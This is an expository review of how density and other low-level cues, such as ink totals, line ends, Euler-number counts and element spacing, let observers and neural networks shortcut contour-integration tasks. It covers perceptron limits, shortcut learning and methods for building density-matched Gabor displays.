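# Density and Low-Level Cue Shortcuts in Visual Detection Benchmarks

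## What contour detection tasks are meant to test

In a contour detection task, an observer, either a person or a computer program, decides whether scattered pieces of an image line up into an outline or a path. Vision scientists use these tasks to study how the brain builds objects out of the small edges it registers first. Computer scientists use them to find out whether artificial neural networks can do anything comparable. The results are meaningful only if the observer got the right answers by joining the pieces, which is hard to guarantee. Images with an outline often differ from images without one in simpler ways too, such as how much line they contain, and a program can score well by using that difference alone.

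### One task, two ways to solve it

*Model Cortical Association Fields Account for the Time Course* (Gintautas, Ham and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on the speed of human vision. It used black-and-white images full of short, curved line segments. In the target images, some segments lie along a wobbly, nearly closed outline, called an amoeba, and the rest are randomly oriented. In the other images, all the segments are randomly oriented. People saw one image of each kind side by side for between 20 and 200 milliseconds, then a masking pattern, and had to indicate which side had contained the amoeba.

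A *fragment* is a short stretch of contour, separated from the next by a gap. Fragments that belong to no amoeba are *clutter*. Gintautas and colleagues made the clutter by rotating groups of amoeba fragments at random, so a single clutter fragment looks just like a single amoeba fragment.

The intended solution is *contour integration*, the joining of separate local edges into one extended contour. The process can start from any fragment, link it to a neighbour that continues in roughly the same direction, and repeat from that neighbour. In clutter the chain soon breaks off, because ten fragments in a row hardly ever line up by accident, even though two may. In a target image, a chain that starts on the amoeba runs most of the way round it and returns close to its starting point. Vision scientists call the region around an element where this linking happens the element's association field.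 According to Reuther, Chakravarthi and Martinovic (2025), in *Contour integration in the parafovea and the near periphery*, elements inside that region group together if they are aligned, reasonably similar and close.

Suppose a careless designer put 40 fragments of clutter into every image and then added a 10-fragment outline to the target images. Target images would contain about 50 fragments' worth of ink and the others 40, so a program that adds up dark pixels could classify every image correctly with a threshold at 45. It would give the same answers if the ten extra fragments were clustered in a corner instead of forming an outline.

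Real image sets are rarely that bad, but a weak version of the same difference still goes a long way. Let the amount of ink vary from image to image along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 fragments, so that the two kinds of image overlap heavily. Judging one image at a time with the best threshold, the ink-adding program is right 69% of the time. Shown a target and a non-target together and set to pick the darker, it is right 76% of the time. (In general the second figure is Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. At d = 2 it is already 92%.)

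In a *forced choice*, the observer must say which of two images contains the target, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The images can also be shown one after the other, as in *Top-Down Control in Contour Grouping*, where one display held a path of aligned elements and the other held only randomly oriented ones. The 76% is an *AUC* ("area under the curve") of 0.76. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random target image above a random non-target image, and here the score is the amount of ink. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing people with programs.

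Gintautas and colleagues knew about this danger, so they built targets and clutter from the same sort of fragments, to prevent a program from distinguishing them by total line length, line ends or short gaps. They also compared the summed pixel activity of the two kinds of image and found that the totals varied widely but overlapped almost completely. This rules out a program that simply adds up the ink, but not one that uses other measurements that don't require joining any fragments.

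### Cues that need no joining

A *low-level cue* is a property measurable in small patches or by summing over the image, such as brightness, the number of elements, their density, or line ends. For example, a task might be to decide whether a single unbroken line on an empty background forms a closed loop. An open line has two ends and a loop has none, so a program can answer by checking for line ends, without following the line.

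A *density cue* is a difference in the spacing or number of elements that indicates whether or where a target is present. It can exist even when displays have the same total number of elements. Suppose two displays have 200 elements each, and in one of them a few elements form a path and sit one unit apart, while the background elements sit two units apart. The path is the most crowded strip of that display, so a program that measures local density will find it regardless of how the elements are oriented.

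This is one reason many experimenters prefer Gabor elements to pieces of line. A *Gabor element* is a small blurred patch of stripes with one orientation. Reuther and colleagues used patches whose visible part was at most 0.64 degrees across, somewhat more than half the width of a little finger at arm's length. Seven aligned patches formed the contour, and similar patches with random orientations filled the rest of the screen, a design that goes back to the early 1990s. The observer had to say whether the contour lay left or right of the centre. They based the background spacing on the average distance between contour elements, which by their account virtually rules out a local density cue. Gintautas and colleagues concede that Gabor elements can be placed at about equal densities in target and non-target displays, which is harder to do with their own fragments.

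Gabor elements also suit what is known about the early visual system, because they resemble the patterns that neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to best (Taylor, Hipp and colleagues, 2014, *The development of contour processing*). Each of these neurons has a *receptive field*, the region of the image that can influence it, and the term also applies to the units of an artificial network. A unit with a receptive field 30 pixels wide can register that a line stops, but not that a line 200 pixels long returns to where it began. Detecting that return requires combining information from many places, and Taylor and colleagues point to long-range connections between V1 neurons as the way the brain does this.

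The cleanest way to remove low-level cues is to use a *matched pair*, a target image and a non-target image that are identical except for the property under test. With Gabor elements, the non-target can be a copy of the target display in which only the elements on the path are turned to random orientations. This removes the alignment but preserves every element's position and contrast, so count, spacing and average brightness stay the same. This works less well with line fragments because rotating a fragment about its centre moves its ends, which changes the gaps to its neighbours as well as the alignment.

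### Shortcuts, and why ordinary test sets miss them

The ink-adding program follows a *shortcut*, a rule that gives correct answers on a given image set without the ability the task was meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account, collects examples from many fields and argues that they are one phenomenon. For instance, a network that seems to recognise cows may fail when the cow stands on a beach, because grass predicted cows well enough in its training photographs.

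In their toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it drops to guessing when stars and moons also appear in the other positions. It had therefore learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

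Shape and location both classify the training pictures correctly. *Shortcuts*, the same researchers' popular version in The Gradient, points out that there is therefore no reason to expect the network to prefer shape, however obvious shape looks to a human. Counting white pixels also works, because the moons are smaller than the stars; this is the ink-adding program with the colours reversed. No test on pictures from the same source can tell the three rules apart, because they agree on every such picture. Telling them apart requires an *out-of-distribution test*, which uses images whose incidental properties differ from those of the training images. Moving the objects reveals whether the network relies on location, and randomising their size reveals whether it relies on the pixel count.

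The type of network matters as well. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have used the location shortcut. A network may also favour a less reliable cue over a more reliable one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained a common image network, ResNet-18, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network relied on the colour of the larger shape more than an ideal classifier would, even when that colour was the less reliable guide. They explain such results by "availability", meaning how easily a network can extract a feature. (Below, an available cue is one that some classifier could succeed with, whether or not it is easy to extract.) The total darkness of an image is probably easy to extract and the alignment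 of a long chain of fragments is probably not, so if a contour task contains an ink difference, a network could easily learn to use that instead of the contour.

### Available, used, necessary

Discussions of contour tasks often conflate three claims that need quite different evidence: that a cue is available in the images, that a particular observer uses it, and that nobody could solve the task without global integration.

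A *cue-only baseline* is a classifier trained on nothing but one cue. If it beats chance on images outside its training set, the cue is *available*. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, ran a similar test on a benchmark of spatial questions about videos. They trained a language model on part of the benchmark's questions and answers, without the videos, and tested it on the rest. Its score rose from 24.7 to 42.7, partly because "2" was the right answer to more than half of the counting questions. They rightly say that the probe "audits the data, not a model".

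A baseline that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives examples from a language task in which a classifier must judge whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier given only the second sentence got some items wrong, but one also given a single noun from the first sentence got them right by using a trivial pattern. The same can happen with images. Total line length and the number of fragments may each be useless for separating targets from non-targets, even though length per fragment separates them quite well.

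A cue-only baseline cannot show whether an observer *uses* the cue, because the baseline is a different classifier, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) points out. Testing this requires changing the cue and seeing how the observer responds. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew handwritten digits in textures and trained simple classifiers on image features from ten sources, most of them existing networks. When every digit had its own texture in training, the classifiers were right 98.7% of the time on new images that kept the pairing. When digits were given the textures of other digits, accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The classifiers nearly always named the digit that had been paired with the texture, which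 is clear evidence that they used the texture cue.

Such conflict tests can mislead. A well-known series had suggested that networks trained on photographs rely on texture where people rely on shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture in those images also filled the background, so there was more of it, and that a network can follow one cue in a conflict without normally depending on it. They instead weakened one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away much of the texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, which breaks up local shape. People kept 76% under the same shuffling. However, a network may fail on a damaged image merely because its training included nothing like it. Matched pairs largely avoid this problem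 because both images look ordinary. If the answers change with density while alignment stays fixed, the observer is using density.

A model can also make little use of an available cue. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) examines the same sentence task. A model that read only the second sentence scored 70%, and one that read both scored 91%. Srikanth and Rudinger then rewrote the first sentence in 300 items to change the correct answer without changing the second sentence. The model that read both sentences gave the new correct answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of rewrite, and in 42% for the sixth. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance. That seems a sensible default, but it would have been wrong for most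 items here.

The claim that global integration is *necessary* is the strongest of the three because it covers every program anyone might write, so a single counterexample refutes it. Designers sometimes base this claim on how they built the images. *Director Field Model of the Primary Visual Cortex for Contour Detection* describes clutter made from shuffled and rotated pieces of targets, matched in curvature, brightness and "other local statistics", so that detection should be impossible without long-range integration. But this matching defeats only programs that rely on the statistics the designers thought to match. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found a counterexample for their own task with closed and open outlines, where a network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels still reached close to 90%.

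Their result does not mean that people solve the task patch by patch. Someone may trace the whole outline even though a glance at the line ends would have been enough. Likewise, if a hundred programs fail, the next one may still succeed. To establish necessity, one has to state exactly what the rival programs may compute, such as any count of small patterns in the image, and then prove that no such program gets every image right.

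## Which global properties can be decided by counting local patterns

The simplest rival for which such a proof exists is a *local-count classifier*, a program that scores every small patch of the image using only the pixels in that patch, adds the scores, and answers "target" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Examples include the ink-adding program, whose patches are single pixels, and a program that counts line ends, whose patches are a few pixels wide.

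Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, worked out what such programs can and cannot do. They wrote the rule as

Σ αᵢφᵢ(X) > θ

where X is the image, φᵢ is 1 if a certain patch contains a certain pattern and 0 if it doesn't, αᵢ is the weight of that pattern, and θ is the threshold. They called such a machine a perceptron, after an early learning machine, and a "diameter-limited" one if no patch exceeds a fixed width. The weights may differ from place to place, so whatever these machines can't do, a plain pattern counter can't do either.

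Counting local patterns is enough to recognise a drawing of exactly one triangle, without comparing the three sides with each other. In this example from Minsky and Papert, each corner scores one point. Patches of blank paper, straight line or solid black score nothing, and a patch containing anything else, such as a free line end, scores a huge number of points. A total below four then means that the page shows one triangle or is empty, because no other figure has so few corners and no loose ends.

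### Why connectedness is out of reach

Whether a figure is all in one piece is harder to decide. Minsky and Papert's proof needs only four drawings. Each can consist of four long horizontal lines, numbered 1 to 4 from top to bottom and joined in pairs at each end. Each end can be joined in two ways. In the "stacked" way, 1 joins 2 and 3 joins 4. In the "nested" way, 2 joins 3, and a wider curve around the outside joins 1 to 4. The lines form two separate loops if both ends are joined the same way, and a single loop if the ends differ.

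Now suppose the lines are so long that no patch covers both ends. Let S be the total score when both ends are stacked, L the change in the total when the left end switches to nested, and R the change when the right end does. Since no patch covers both ends, L is the same whether the right end is stacked or nested. The four totals are therefore S, S + L, S + R and S + L + R.

The single loops score S + L and S + R. Both scores must exceed the threshold, so their sum, 2S + L + R, must exceed twice the threshold. The drawings with two loops score S and S + L + R. Neither score may exceed the threshold, so their sum can't exceed twice the threshold. But this sum is also 2S + L + R, so no choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

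Larger patches don't help, because one can always draw longer lines. A more complex way of scoring each patch, even a deep neural network, doesn't help either if the program then only adds up the scores.

The proof rules out only perfect accuracy. If S is 0 and L and R are both 1, the four totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a threshold of one half classifies three of the four drawings correctly. A benchmark contains only some of the possible figures, and a program that provably fails in general may do very well on them.

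Minsky and Papert were more interested in limiting the number of pixels in a pattern than its width, so the pixels could lie anywhere in the image. Convexity, for example, can be checked with patterns of only three pixels, because a figure is convex if no two of its points have a midpoint outside it. Connectedness again cannot be decided under such a limit. Suppose four solid horizontal bars are separated by three gaps of four squares each, and some of the squares in the gaps are black. The figure is connected if every gap contains at least one black square, so it is connected with 4, 1 and 1 black squares in the gaps but not with 3, 3 and 0. Yet both figures have six black squares in the gaps, with six pairs in the same gap and nine pairs in different gaps.

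Suppose some set of weights on single squares and pairs could classify all such figures correctly. Averaging those weights over every reshuffling of the gaps and of the squares within them would give weights that also work. But the result would then depend only on those three counts, which are equal here, so no such weights exist. The general proof extends this to patterns of any fixed number of pixels. For connectedness, that number has to grow at least roughly as the square root of the number of pixels in the image.

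The difficulty comes from relying on a sum of small patterns. No such sum can decide connectedness, but the same paper gives a short program that does so while storing only two positions at a time. The program scans the image and follows each boundary it comes to.

### The Euler number

Minsky and Papert expanded this work into the book *Perceptrons* (1969). Vilfan's *The Complexity of Finite Functions* (1972) summarised the book's results on topological properties, which are properties that survive any stretching or bending of the figure, and added some new ones. His machines slide a window of k by k pixels over the image, count how often each pattern occurs, and can then perform any computation on the counts, not just compare a weighted sum with a threshold. They still can't decide connectedness, because Vilfan showed that a connected and a disconnected figure can have exactly the same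 counts. They can compute the Euler number, and every other topological property they can decide is a function of it. His summary table for *Perceptrons* has the same entries for the classical machines.

The *Euler number* is the number of connected pieces minus the number of holes, as Yao, He and colleagues (2015), in *A novel bit-quad-based Euler number computing algorithm*, define it. The letter O has Euler number 0, B has −1, and i, with its separate dot, has 2. Counting pieces alone or holes alone requires a view of the whole figure, but their difference doesn't. Gray (1971), in *Local Properties of Binary Images in Two Dimensions*, called it "locally countable", along with area and perimeter, and his formula uses windows of just two by two pixels:

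E = (Q₁ − Q₃ − 2Q_D) / 4

Q₁ is the number of windows with exactly one black pixel, Q₃ the number with exactly three, and Q_D the number with two black pixels diagonally opposite each other. This version treats pixels that touch only at a corner as joined. Treating them as separate changes the minus before 2Q_D to a plus. The windows overlap and extend past the edge of the figure into the white surround.

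A single black pixel is the only black pixel in each of the four windows that contain it, so E = 4/4 = 1. A ring of eight black pixels around an empty centre has one window with a single black pixel at each outer corner, so Q₁ = 4. The four windows that include the empty centre have three black pixels each, so Q₃ = 4 and E = 0, which is one piece minus one hole.

| Figure | Q₁ | Q₃ | Q_D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
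| Single pixel | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Solid 3×3 square | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3×3 ring, empty centre | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same ring without the middle pixel of its top side | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Two pixels touching at a corner | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two pixels far apart | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The formula works because it counts corners. A window with one black pixel marks a corner that points outward, and a window with three marks one that points inward. The outer boundary of a piece makes one full turn, so its outward corners outnumber its inward ones by four. Around a hole, the inward corners outnumber the outward ones by four. Each piece therefore adds 4 to Q₁ − Q₃ and each hole subtracts 4. The diagonal term handles the cases where two corners meet at a point.

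A very simple learner can find such a rule from examples. In *Learning an Artificial Neural Network for Discovering Combinations of Bit-Quads*, Arce, Sossa and colleagues (2022) trained a single weighted sum to compute the Euler number from the counts of the 16 possible windows, using 400 random images of 4 by 4 pixels. Thirteen weights ended up near zero and the other three near 1 or −1, which matches a shorter formula that people had already worked out by hand. Other starting weights led to formulas that were new to the literature, and these were correct on every test image, up to 320 by 240 pixels. Because the network was given the counts, the experiment doesn't show how easily a network trained on raw pixels would learn to count windows.

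The number of holes equals the number of pieces minus E, so if the designer of a contour task fixes the number of pieces, a local count gives the number of holes and is enough to tell closed from open. In the table, the ring and the broken ring are each one piece, and they score 0 and 1. This may partly explain why a network limited to small patches did so well on Funke and colleagues' closed and open outlines. Varying the number of pieces independently of closure removes this cue, because a ring with a stray dot beside it scores 1, just like the broken ring alone. Tests that ask vision-language models about loops need the same precaution.

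An outline made of separate fragments, by contrast, encloses no hole in the topological sense, because the background runs through every gap. Ten dashes have an Euler number of 10 whether they form a circle or are scattered. When fragments are solid and don't touch, the Euler number equals the number of fragments, so it carries no information about closure. It does let a program limited to two-by-two windows count the fragments exactly and exploit any difference in their number.

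### From a difference in counts to accuracy

How much such a difference is worth depends on how much the counts vary anyway. If target images have d more fragments on average, and the counts in both kinds of image follow bell curves with standard deviation s, the formula from the ink-adding example becomes

AUC = Φ(d / (s√2))

The √2 appears because the AUC compares two images, and the variances of their counts add. With s = 10, a difference of 5 fragments gives an AUC of 0.64. If the two standard deviations differ, the square root of the sum of their squares replaces s√2.

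Summing over many patches can turn a negligible difference into a large one. If a patch's score is on average only a twentieth of a standard deviation higher in target images, one patch gives an AUC of 0.51, barely above chance. Over 1,600 independent patches, the difference between the totals grows 1,600-fold but their standard deviation only 40-fold, so d/s is 2 and the AUC is 0.92. Neighbouring patches in a real image resemble each other, so it takes more of them to reach the same AUC, but a large image has enough.

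A count can be a cue even when its average is the same in targets and non-targets. Suppose both kinds of image have 50 fragments on average, with a standard deviation of 10 in non-targets and 20 in targets. The AUC of the count is 0.5, but a program that answers "target" whenever the count is unusually high or low is right 66% of the time. A diameter-limited perceptron can't apply a rule with two cut-offs (Minsky and Papert prove that it can't even recognise a picture with exactly one black point), but any network with another layer after the sum can. A designer who checks only the averages, or only the AUC of each count, will miss this cue.

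### Julesz's textures

Researchers studying how people see texture have tried to make images indistinguishable by matching their statistics up to a chosen order. First-order statistics are the proportions of black and white. Second-order statistics measure how often two points have given colours, such as both black, for every distance and direction between them. Third-order statistics do the same for triangles of points, and so on.

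In 1962, Bela Julesz of Bell Laboratories began to ask why people can tell some textures apart instantly and others only after careful inspection. About a decade later, he and his co-workers proposed that people can't tell two textures apart at a glance if their first- and second-order statistics are the same. *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture* (Yellott, 1993) reports that this proposal, which became known as the Julesz conjecture, survived many experimental tests during the 1970s.

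Later counterexamples included textures made of small groups of four discs. *On perceptual analyzers underlying visual texture discrimination* (Caelli, Julesz and Gilbert, 1978) reports that some of the discs could nearly line up even when the pair statistics matched, and that people saw the difference without effort. Other pairs of textures differed in corners, closure or the number of line ends.

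The most striking pair is the "even" and "odd" textures. In both, the squares of the first row and first column are coloured black or white by coin toss. The rest are then filled in so that every two-by-two block contains an even number of black squares in the even texture, or an odd number in the odd texture. Any three squares of a block are as random as coin tosses, and together they determine the fourth. Pairs and triples of squares therefore have the same statistics in both textures, at least on average. People still tell the textures apart easily, and so would a local-count classifier with two-by-two patches, because a single block is enough to identify the texture.

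Julesz (1981), in *A Theory of Preattentive Texture Discrimination Based on First-Order Statistics of Textons*, gave up the conjecture and proposed that people compare the densities of a few local features, which he called textons. He listed colour, elongated blobs such as line segments, and the ends of those blobs. He argued that line ends produced the visible texture differences that had seemed to come from closure. When he equalised the numbers of segments and line ends, textures of closed and open shapes looked alike at a glance, even though a single closed shape was easy to tell from a single open one.

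Two of his demonstrations support the idea that local features mattered more than overall statistics. In one, he repeated a random four-by-four block of dots at regular intervals within random noise. This changed the second-order statistics considerably, but people could not see the repetition. When the repeated block contained vertical bars instead, they saw it at once, although the second-order difference was equally large. In the other, he applied the even and odd rules to squares whose corners lay further apart. The textures still looked different when the corners were two dots apart, but not when they were three dots apart. The rule was as strict as before, but it no longer produced distinctive small blobs.

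Yellott later objected that most of the famous counterexamples matched only on average, over infinitely many or infinitely large images. Actual samples of the even and odd textures, 50 by 50 squares in size, differ visibly in their measured second- and third-order statistics. He constructed other pairs of images that have exactly equal second-order statistics but look different at a glance, so the conjecture still fails. But he also proved that different images can't be matched exactly in their third-order statistics, because two finite images that share those statistics are identical apart from a possible shift. Kingdom, Hayes and Field (2001) report a later claim that pair statistics are already enough to specify an image. Given Yellott's examples, that claim must rest on a stricter definition of pair statistics. Such statistics can specify a whole image because they include pairs or triples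 at every distance. Vilfan similarly notes that if the window of his counting machines may be any set of a given number of points, however far apart, the counts are enough to reconstruct the whole figure.

For a benchmark, matching on average is the more useful goal, because a difference between two particular images doesn't help a classifier unless it correlates with the label across the whole set. If the two kinds of image have equal third-order statistics on average, every weighted sum of triple counts has the same mean for both, so d is zero. The spread of these sums can still differ. Yellott found that as images get larger, the statistics of even and odd images settle towards their averages much more slowly than expected, so a rule with two cut-offs could probably separate these images from ones made by pure coin tosses.

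The order of a statistic is also a poor measure of how hard it is to exploit. People and programs can easily detect a fourth-order difference confined to a two-by-two block, but a second-order difference spread over long distances may be invisible to people and too wide to fit in any patch of a local-count classifier. A designer who wants to block local shortcuts should therefore match all the patterns within a patch of a given size, rather than all those of a given order.

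Contour displays set a limit to this, because a contour is itself made of relations between neighbours. A display of 200 randomly oriented Gabor elements with about six neighbours each has about 600 neighbouring pairs. If a pair counts as aligned when both elements point within 15 degrees of the line between them, one pair in 36 is aligned by chance, or about 17 per display, with a standard deviation of about 4. A path of ten aligned elements adds about nine more. By the formula above, a program that counts aligned pairs, without linking them into chains, reaches an AUC of more than 0.9, even if the displays match perfectly in number, spacing and brightness. The designer can plant extra aligned pairs in the non-target displays, but a program with somewhat larger patches can then count aligned triples. Planting longer chains would further increase the patch size the program needs, but eventually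 the non-target displays would contain contours too.

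## Human experiments that equate the density of contour and background

The aligned-pair calculation was based on the assumption that the two kinds of display match perfectly in number, spacing and brightness. Psychologists who study how people join edges also need matched displays, but their first ones were poorly matched.

### Rows of dots and bars

*Evaluating Accounts of Human Contour Integration Using Psychophysical And Computational Methods* (Lovell, 2002) describes a 1975 study in which Uttal asked people to detect lines of dots hidden among other dots. They detected straight lines more easily than curved ones. Detection fell by as much as 20% when Uttal spaced the dots of a line irregularly, so even spacing had evidently helped. Because dots have no orientation, position was the only cue.

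Beck, Rosenfeld and Ivry (1989) hid rows of oriented elements, either short bars or irregular blobs of about the same size, among similar elements. When the elements pointed along the row, people found the bars faster and more reliably than the blobs. When the elements lay across the row, people did better with the blobs. The straight edges mattered. However, Hess, May and Dumoulin object in *Contour integration* that experimenters of this period did not control density, which makes it hard to infer how the visual system combines the responses of single neurons.

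A contour can be much denser than its background even when the average distance between nearest neighbours is the same in both. For example, if dots are scattered at random with an average of one per square centimetre, the average distance from a dot to its nearest neighbour is half a centimetre. If a straight row of dots half a centimetre apart is added, a dot in the middle of the row has an average of 7.8 other dots within 1.1 centimetres, about twice the 3.8 around a typical scattered dot, because four other dots from the row also fall within that distance.

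Bars cause a further problem because they excite receptive fields of many sizes. A bar has sharp edges, but it is also a dark smudge when blurred. One long receptive field could cover several bars in a straight row and respond to them as a single streak, without any process that joins the bars. Beck and his co-workers looked for signs of this by comparing reaction times with the outputs of coarse filters, and found no correlation. Lovell points out that they had assumed a linear relation between the two.

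### A path of Gabor elements

Field, Hayes and Hess (1993) designed a display to remove both problems. They laid out an invisible path of straight segments, each turned from the one before by a set "path angle". They placed a Gabor element at the middle of each segment, pointing along the path, and filled the rest of the display with randomly oriented Gabor elements at the same density. The stripes of a Gabor element all have the same width, so it mainly activates receptive fields of a matching size. Neighbouring elements on the path were about half a degree apart, or 4λ, where λ is the wavelength of the stripes (the width of one light and one dark stripe together). Observers saw two displays and said which one contained the path.

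Observers were right nearly every time when the path was straight, according to Lovell's summary. *Contour Integration and Principles of Perceptual Grouping* (Persike, 2008) reports that they were right 75% of the time at a path angle of about 45° and were guessing at about 60°. When the elements lay across the path instead of along it, observers fell to 75% at a path angle of only 15°. When the experimenters turned each element away from the path by a random amount of up to 30°, observers were close to guessing.

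Spacing mattered less. Moving all the elements closer together, to 1λ, improved performance by about 10%, and moving them apart to 7.2λ, the equipment's maximum, reduced it by about as much. Randomising the phase of the elements (where the light and dark stripes fall within each patch) had no significant effect. This is evidence against the idea that a single long receptive field detects the path by adding up light along it, because light stripes in one element would cancel dark stripes in the next.

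Field, Hayes and Hess concluded that neurons responding to neighbouring elements strengthen each other's responses, most of all when a smooth curve without a change of bend can pass through both elements. This pattern of interaction was the original association field.

Later experiments test whether people can find the path by density alone. Hess and colleagues distinguish "snakes", whose elements point along the path, "ladders", whose elements lie across it, and "ropes", whose elements all slant the same way relative to it. Rotating every path element by the same angle turns one kind into another without changing the positions, and an ideal observer would do equally well on all three. People find snakes most easily and can hardly detect ropes at all. Any density cue would be the same in a rope as in a snake, so it can't be enough for people to find the path, though it could still help them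 when the elements are also aligned.

### The spacing ratio D

Kovács and Julesz (1993) varied the density of the background. Their ratio D is the average spacing of the background elements divided by the spacing of the contour elements. When D = 1 the spacings are equal, and when D is below 1 the background is denser than the contour.

Gervan, Berencsi and Kovacs (2011), in *Vision First?*, used a version with egg-shaped contours, a contour spacing of 8λ and D = 0.9. The background spacing was therefore 0.9 × 8λ = 7.2λ. Density varies with the inverse square of spacing, so the background was (8/7.2)² ≈ 1.23 times as dense as it would have been at the contour's spacing. Someone who joined each element to its nearest neighbour would tend to stray from the contour into the background.

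Every display in this experiment contained an egg-shaped contour, and people had to say which way its narrow end pointed. Knowing that a contour was present did not help them, so a density difference could help only if it made the outline visible.

Some papers define D in terms of densities, which causes confusion. Taylor and colleagues describe it as the density of the background divided by that of the contour, and give 0.67 as the lowest D at which adults can detect a contour. This limit makes sense if D is a ratio of spacings, because it means adults can detect a contour in a background up to about 2.2 times as dense as one with the contour's spacing. If D were a ratio of densities, lowering it would make the contour denser relative to the background and therefore easier to find, and there would be no reason for a lower limit.

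The same review reports limits of 0.84 for children aged five to six and 0.70 for those aged 13 to 14, from a test in which people point to contours on a series of cards. However, D doesn't fully capture the difficulty. In another study, children aged seven to nine needed D = 1 when contour elements were 9λ apart, but did nearly as well as adults at 4.5λ. The adult limit depends much less on the absolute distance between elements.

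Setting D below 1 stops nearness from favouring the contour, but it reverses the density difference instead of removing it. The contour then runs through a band emptier than its surroundings, and a program could look for the emptiest band. Setting D to exactly 1 doesn't guarantee equal density either, because D compares only averages.

### What equal averages can hide

Persike reports that Braun checked the displays of Kovács and co-workers by measuring the distances from each element to all its neighbours within a certain range. Background elements had neighbours at many distances, none much more common than the others. For contour elements, the distribution had peaks at 6λ and 12λ, because the experimenters had placed them at a constant spacing of 6λ. A program could look for the contour by counting pairs of elements at those distances, without using orientation.

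This affected Kovács and Julesz's well-known claim that people find closed contours far more easily than open ones. In their experiments, as the elements moved apart, performance fell by half at a spacing of 6λ for closed contours and 3.3λ for open ones. Removing just two elements from a closed contour of 12 reduced people to guessing. But a closed contour also contains more of the telltale distances. A ring of 12 elements has 24 (12 between neighbours and 12 between next-but-one elements), while an open row of 12 has 21 (11 and 10). The relative difference shrinks as contours get longer.

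Braun (1999), in *On the detection of salient contours*, found that detection levels off once a contour has at least ten elements and is visible for at least 200 milliseconds. In displays without the spacing cue, and with contours of 21 elements, Braun still found an advantage for closed contours, but it was much smaller, according to Persike. It also faded gradually as elements disappeared. The spacing cue probably explains only part of the difference from Kovács and Julesz's results. Their open contours also extended further from the centre of the display, where people are worse at contour integration, and losing two elements matters less in a contour of 21.

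### Placing the elements

The simplest way to make a display is to place the contour first and then add background elements one by one at random positions, rejecting any that fall within a minimum distance of an existing element. This prevents overlaps and tight clumps, but it can also leave empty strips beside the contour. Suppose contour elements lie one unit apart on a straight path and the minimum distance is 0.8. A background element must be at least √(0.8² − 0.5²) ≈ 0.62 units from the path halfway between two contour elements, and further away elsewhere. The path therefore has a corridor around it, about 1.25 units wide, that contains no background elements. The minimum distance also leaves gaps around background elements, but these elements rarely line up to form a long corridor.

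A second approach starts from a grid. Persike filled a hexagonal grid with 225 positions, laid a contour of 12 elements over it, and deleted the grid positions that the contour covered. The density inside closed contours often differed from the density outside, so Persike added elements to the interior until the two were similar. Persike then used Braun's algorithm to move the background elements off the grid in many small random steps, and a similar procedure to vary the distances between contour elements until they resembled those in the background. Finally, Persike placed a Gabor element at each position.

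These steps control for the overall number of elements, their average spacing, the regular spacing of the contour, and a crowded or empty interior. The grid can introduce a new cue if the random shifts are too small. The background then keeps traces of its original rows, and a curved contour stands out because it cuts across them.

Researchers no longer have to write such algorithms themselves. GERT, the Grouping Elements Rendering Toolbox, is a free set of MATLAB programs designed mainly to embed a contour in a field of randomly positioned elements without creating a local density cue. It can draw the elements as Gabor patches, round blobs, letters or polygons. An experimenter can therefore replace the oriented elements with round ones to check whether people find the contour from the positions alone.

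Another precaution is to control element counts over large areas. In *Correcting visual acuity beyond 20/20 improves contour element detection and integration*, Keane, Silverstein and colleagues (2024) asked people which quadrant of the screen contained a ring of 12 Gabor elements. The target quadrant never contained a unique number of elements relative to neighbouring quadrants. Otherwise, an observer could do well by choosing the quadrant whose count differed from the others. But this rule can create a weaker cue. If three quadrants contain 30 elements each and the fourth contains 31, the fourth can't be the target, and a guess among the other three is right 33% of the time instead of 25%.

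Putting equal numbers of elements in each quadrant also doesn't equalise the spacing within a quadrant. The number of background elements in this experiment ranged from 36 to 464, depending on how well the person was doing, while the ring's elements stayed 1.93 degrees apart. On a screen area about 20 degrees wide and high, the average background spacing would be roughly 2.9 degrees with 36 elements and 0.9 degrees with 464, giving a D of about 1.5 and 0.5 respectively. The ring's elements were therefore closer together than the background elements on the easiest trials and farther apart on the hardest.

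### How much of a density cue remains

To test the grid method, Persike generated 50,000 displays and connected each element to its natural neighbours, the elements directly around it. Persike then compared the distances between contour elements, between background elements, and between contour and background elements. If spacing contained no information, all three distributions would be the same. They agreed "reasonably well", and Persike concluded that people most likely relied on orientation alone.

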